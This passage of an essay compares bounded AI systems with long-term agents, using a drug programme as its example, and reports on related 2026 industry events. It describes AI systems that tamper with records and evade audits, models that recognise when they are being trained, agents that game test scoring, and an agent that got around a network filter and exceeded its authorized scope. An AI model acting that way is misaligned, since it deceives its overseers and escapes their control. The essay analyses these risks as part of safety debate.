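In June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit set up to develop the Scientist AI. In the short term, it plans to adapt existing language models to estimate risks, although these models learned by imitating people. In the longer term, it plans to train a Scientist AI from scratch.

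By October 2026 LawZero had published more theory than software. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal safety argument in July. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might learn to recognize when it is being trained. That would make behavioural tests less reliable, but the experiment doesn't show that a Scientist AI would work.

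Later in July, LawZero (2026) said Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate "core components" of the system at scale. LawZero does not appear to have released a complete Scientist AI, so nobody can yet compare one with an ordinary language model on a medical problem.

### Running a drug programme without a lasting agent

The three proposals would leave different amounts of the tuberculosis programme to people.

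| Proposal | What it could do unaided | Where people or agents come in |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Rank drug targets, design molecules, compare trial designs | People carry out every step and decide what to ask next |
| Drexler's services | The same, plus run laboratory robots, order supplies and monitor trial data within set budgets | People choose the strategy and rewrite tasks when results surprise them; some services are short-lived agents |
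| Scientist AI | Weigh theories of the disease, estimate a drug's risks, find the most informative experiment | People or robots run the experiments; doctors decide what risk is acceptable |

None of these systems can decide how much risk is worth taking. A 9% chance of liver damage would rule out a vaccine for healthy children, but doctors might accept it in a drug for patients whose tuberculosis resists every other treatment.

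Having people carry out or approve each step need not delay drug development much. Suppose chemists need 50 rounds of design and testing to find a good molecule, and each round takes two days in the laboratory. A day of human review per round would lengthen the work from 100 days to 150, a small delay in a programme whose trials take years.

During a flood, a pharmacist could not check every delivery route in time. If 200 clinics needed new routes within the hour and she took three minutes to check each one, she would need ten hours. The ministry would need an agent for this, but the agent could be one of Drexler's services, with a list of approved suppliers, limits on its orders and an assignment that ended when the roads reopened.

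## Whether bounded systems can compete

The ministry's flood agent stops when the roads reopen, but a neighbouring country might keep its agent running and put it in charge of the whole health budget. If that country got better results, other governments would copy it, and companies that sold only bounded systems would lose customers. Bounded systems could fall out of use because other systems worked faster, even if the bounded ones were good enough to cure a disease.

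### Why agents might win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* claims that agents earn more than systems that only inform people, because an agent doesn't have to wait for anyone. Gwern bases this on Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose people's decisions take up a fraction *h* of the time, and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

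1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and rivals that don't wait for a person will get to the good trades first.

Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used programs to check for blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the people on the other team made mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

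Most of the time in drug development is spent waiting for cells and patients, so human review slows it relatively little. If reviews took up six months of a ten-year programme, skipping them would shorten it by only about 5%. But if AI cut the other nine and a half years to two, the reviews would take up a fifth of the total, and the ministry would be under more pressure to drop them.

Gwern also claims that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study and what to compute. Suppose a system has to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows without error whether a dose works. It may need 999 tests if it fixes the list in advance, but it can finish in ten if it chooses each dose after seeing the last result, halving the range every time. Gwern gives several real examples, including medical trials that stop early once the answer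 is clear.

Both claims are convincing against Karnofsky's tools, which leave every action to people, but much weaker against bounded systems in general. The dose-finding system chooses its own tests, but it needs no goal beyond finding the dose and no access beyond those 1,000 tests. Trading programs also act without waiting for approval, and someone who works in high-frequency trading has pointed out that firms tightly restrict what the programs can do.

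### People with short-term systems

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that people could compete with an AI system that has long-term goals. They expect AI to surpass people at many technical jobs, and they accept that someone may build such a system, but its rivals would be people with powerful short-term AI of their own. They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the second firm gains an advantage only if AI is also much better at the chief executive's job.

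They doubt that it would be, because extra intelligence helps less with predictions about the distant future. A simple model of a chaotic system, such as the weather, shows why. If a forecast's error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a useless size *E* after

*t* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

If a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown 1,000-fold, the forecast is useful for about 20 days. A system that started with measurements 1,000 times as precise could forecast only about 20 days further ahead.

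Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. In the comments, Paul Christiano called this the weakest part of the essay. Firms also choose leaders for their experience and other skills, which lowers the average score even if intelligence matters a great deal.

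Training is another obstacle to long-term systems. Suppose a system earns a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the reward about 60% of the time on a ten-step task, but only about once in 10,000 tries on a 180-step task. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a ministry can't repeat a year to try a different policy. METR's time horizons show that developers have made much more progress on this since 2022 than the essay might suggest, but those horizons are still measured in hours of human work rather than years.

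A reader of Barak and Edelman objected that science also needs long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious the outline would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This is a fair objection to treating research as a series of short jobs that people can grade immediately. But Perelman finished what Hamilton had started, so a research programme can last longer than any one contributor's part in it.

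A more serious difficulty is that a long-term system may not need good forecasts. It could gather money and computing power, which would be useful in almost any future. If one firm grows by 10% a year and another by 7%, the first will be more than twice as large after thirty years, even if neither can predict anything beyond next year. But the firm with a human chief executive can reinvest its profits too, so the AI firm would need some other advantage, such as a willingness to break laws that its rival obeyed.

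### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

Christiano agreed that AI's advantage would probably be greatest in short, well-defined work. He thought deliberately focusing on such work could delay the worst dangers significantly, though not indefinitely. He mainly disagreed about whether the most useful systems would stay short-term.

Barak and Edelman suggested that even if a long-term system turned out to be very capable, developers might extract useful short-term parts from it. Their example was the chess program Stockfish, whose developers borrowed ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Christiano replied that extraction seemed extremely difficult, that it wasn't clear how to do it even in principle, and that Stockfish didn't look like a successful case. He seems right about Stockfish, because borrowing ideas from a program is different from removing a harmless part of it and using that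 part.

Developers wouldn't need to extract anything if they could train short-term systems directly. But Christiano described how competition might turn those systems into long-term ones without anyone wanting it:

1. A company can judge an AI system's code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code reveals more, so companies that do so get better software.
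2. The system learns to write code that works, but it may also learn to hide complaints or falsify records.
3. The company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the system against it.
4. The system learns either to stop tampering or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later.

A system that learns to avoid later discovery has to consider what people will find out in the coming weeks, even though the company only wanted good code today.

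Selection could have the same effect without further training. Suppose the ministry has 100 planners, of which 95 care only about this month's score and tamper with it whenever they can. The other five have goals that extend years ahead, so they behave well while anyone is checking. If each audit removes half of the remaining tamperers, about three will be left after five audits, along with all five long-term planners. The ministry would think its planners had become more honest, but most of those left would be the dangerous ones with long-term goals.

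One commenter replied to Christiano that tampering would hurt the companies using these systems, so they would fix it properly, as they try to do with dishonesty among employees. Another expected companies to train away the visible failures and assume they had solved the problem. Christiano's estimate, which he called a wild guess, was about a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

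The second step of his story has looked more plausible since the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test scored them. MONA would avoid the later steps, so finding out whether short-term systems can compete may require comparing the two kinds of training on a real task, as Lindner wanted.

### Stopping everyone else

Yudkowsky worries that one careful developer can't protect the world, because somebody else will eventually build a dangerous system. He concludes that a careful developer has to stop everyone else from doing so with a single *pivotal act*. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". A system powerful enough to stop the other developers would need some other source of safety.

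Yudkowsky claims that a pivotal act requires a very powerful system. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the system must be a long-term maximizer, because a bounded system can also be powerful. A system limited to one task and a fixed list of actions could still be powerful enough to do great harm.

Curing a disease also differs from stopping every other AI developer in the opposition it faces. Tuberculosis bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug but can't plan against the chemists, whereas a pivotal act has to overcome companies and governments that can see it coming and have AI systems of their own. It also has to succeed before the fastest rival finishes, while a cure that arrives five years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. A system might therefore be able to cure most diseases while being far too weak to shut down an AI project abroad.

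In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith points out that a society avoiding superintelligent agents must either prevent them from ever being built or eventually learn to handle them. Bounded systems can deliver medical benefits in the meantime, but that alone doesn't stop other people from building agents, which could later kill the patients who were cured.

Critch agrees that so much power in one place is dangerous, and sees this as a reason not to attempt a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he criticizes the plan for one developer to use safe AI to forcibly shut down all other projects, even without violence. He argues that the intention itself harms institutions that adopt it. It's easy to see how, since a company that planned to disable its rivals would give them a reason to hurry and governments a reason to intervene.

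He would rather many people and institutions bring about the change through smaller acts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that this takes more coordination, but argues that it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. Governments could inspect large data centres, for example, or adopt the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and his colleagues proposed. Bounded systems could help by finding security flaws, and Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI to produce software with mathematical proofs of its security.

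Some supporters of pivotal acts reply that even equally powerful safe systems wouldn't be enough, because attack is easier than defence. That is probably true of some threats, such as an engineered virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, but less clearly true of software, where a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. Christiano raised a different worry, that if people came to depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, the defending systems might join the attack.

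Carlsmith gives the argument some weight, but his billion-dollar example counts against the idea that such a project needs a system with long-term goals. He adds that the research needed to make AI safe may have to be done in a worryingly short time anyway, and he warns against assuming that safety depends on a pivotal act.

### What developers are building

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of their book's online supplement, that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. The companies' own figures from 2026 show how quickly they are handing work over to AI, at least in AI research.

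OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

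Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the rise is less certain than it appears from such precise figures.

Both companies also slowed down in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks.

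On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

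OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has more safeguards in place. As of 7 October, it does not appear to have announced a restart. Its pause is voluntary, and a competitor that keeps training could use the time to catch up.

Demand for agents that can work alone for longer is strong, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the pauses show that limits can have commercial value too, since OpenAI can't sell an agent that it doesn't trust to stay within its assignment. Carlsmith expects companies to want systems that maximize profits over the next year, which he distinguishes from wanting systems that care about the galaxies in the year five trillion. The demand he describes would still push developers well beyond training on the next step. It would favour bounded systems only if developers could make a one-year goal end after a year.

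### The cost of delay

If bounded systems take longer to find cures, people will die while they wait. Suppose a long-term maximizer would deliver certain cures now, and bounded systems would deliver the same cures *D* years later. If the cures prevent *d* deaths a year, the delay costs *d* × *D* lives. Suppose also that using the maximizer adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that kills all *N* people alive. The expected deaths are equal when

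*p* = *d* × *D* / *N*

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) says that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. For a world population of 8.3 billion, the table shows the deaths from each delay and the added risk of catastrophe that would offset them.

| Deaths the cures would prevent each year | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
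| 1 million (roughly tuberculosis alone) | 1 million; 0.01% | 5 million; 0.06% | 10 million; 0.12% |
| 31 million (half of all deaths) | 31 million; 0.4% | 155 million; 1.9% | 310 million; 3.7% |
| 62 million (all deaths) | 62 million; 0.7% | 310 million; 3.7% | 620 million; 7.5% |

A five-year delay would lead to about 5 million deaths from tuberculosis alone. But even an added one-in-1,000 risk that everyone dies would lead to more deaths on average. For a system that could prevent half of all deaths, the delay and the added risk would lead to the same number of deaths on average if the risk were close to 2%.

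These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Both kinds of system deliver equally good cures, which reach everyone immediately.
- Bounded systems add no risk of catastrophe. If they do add some, *p* is the difference between the two risks.
- Death rates and the population stay the same during the delay.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the person's age.
- Only people alive today count in the catastrophe.

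Counting years of life instead of deaths could make the acceptable risk much lower. If a cure gives each patient another ten years on average, and a catastrophe takes forty from each person, it falls from the 1.9% in the table to about 0.5%. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers it further. But if bounded systems could never find the cures, the delay would have no end and the acceptable risk would be much higher.

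Bostrom reaches far higher figures by comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence at all. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

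which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The threshold is very different if bounded systems could deliver the same life extension five years later. Bostrom's later models give everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. At that rate, about 12% of people would die during a five-year wait, and an added risk of about 11% would offset that loss. Fewer than 1% of people actually die each year, and at the real rate the threshold falls to about 3%.

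Those models also include safety research that reduces the risk over time, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the deaths that occur during the wait. In one version, where safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching immediately if the initial risk is 5%, waiting about eight months if it is 20%, and waiting more than nine years if it is 50%.

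Bostrom accepts that an earlier medical breakthrough, perhaps from specialized AI, could justify a much longer wait. If age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose people to less than ten years' worth of today's risk of death. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach people. But in his basic models, death rates drop as soon as superintelligence succeeds, although its treatments might also need trials and time to reach people. If they did, the delay from using bounded systems would look shorter by comparison.

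*Optimal timing for superintelligence* doesn't by itself imply particular policies, its author says, but one reader in the discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in support of developing AI faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warns that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

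In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. He also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. A majority might well choose to wait, but Bostrom points out that old or seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch, because they may not live long enough to benefit from a later one.
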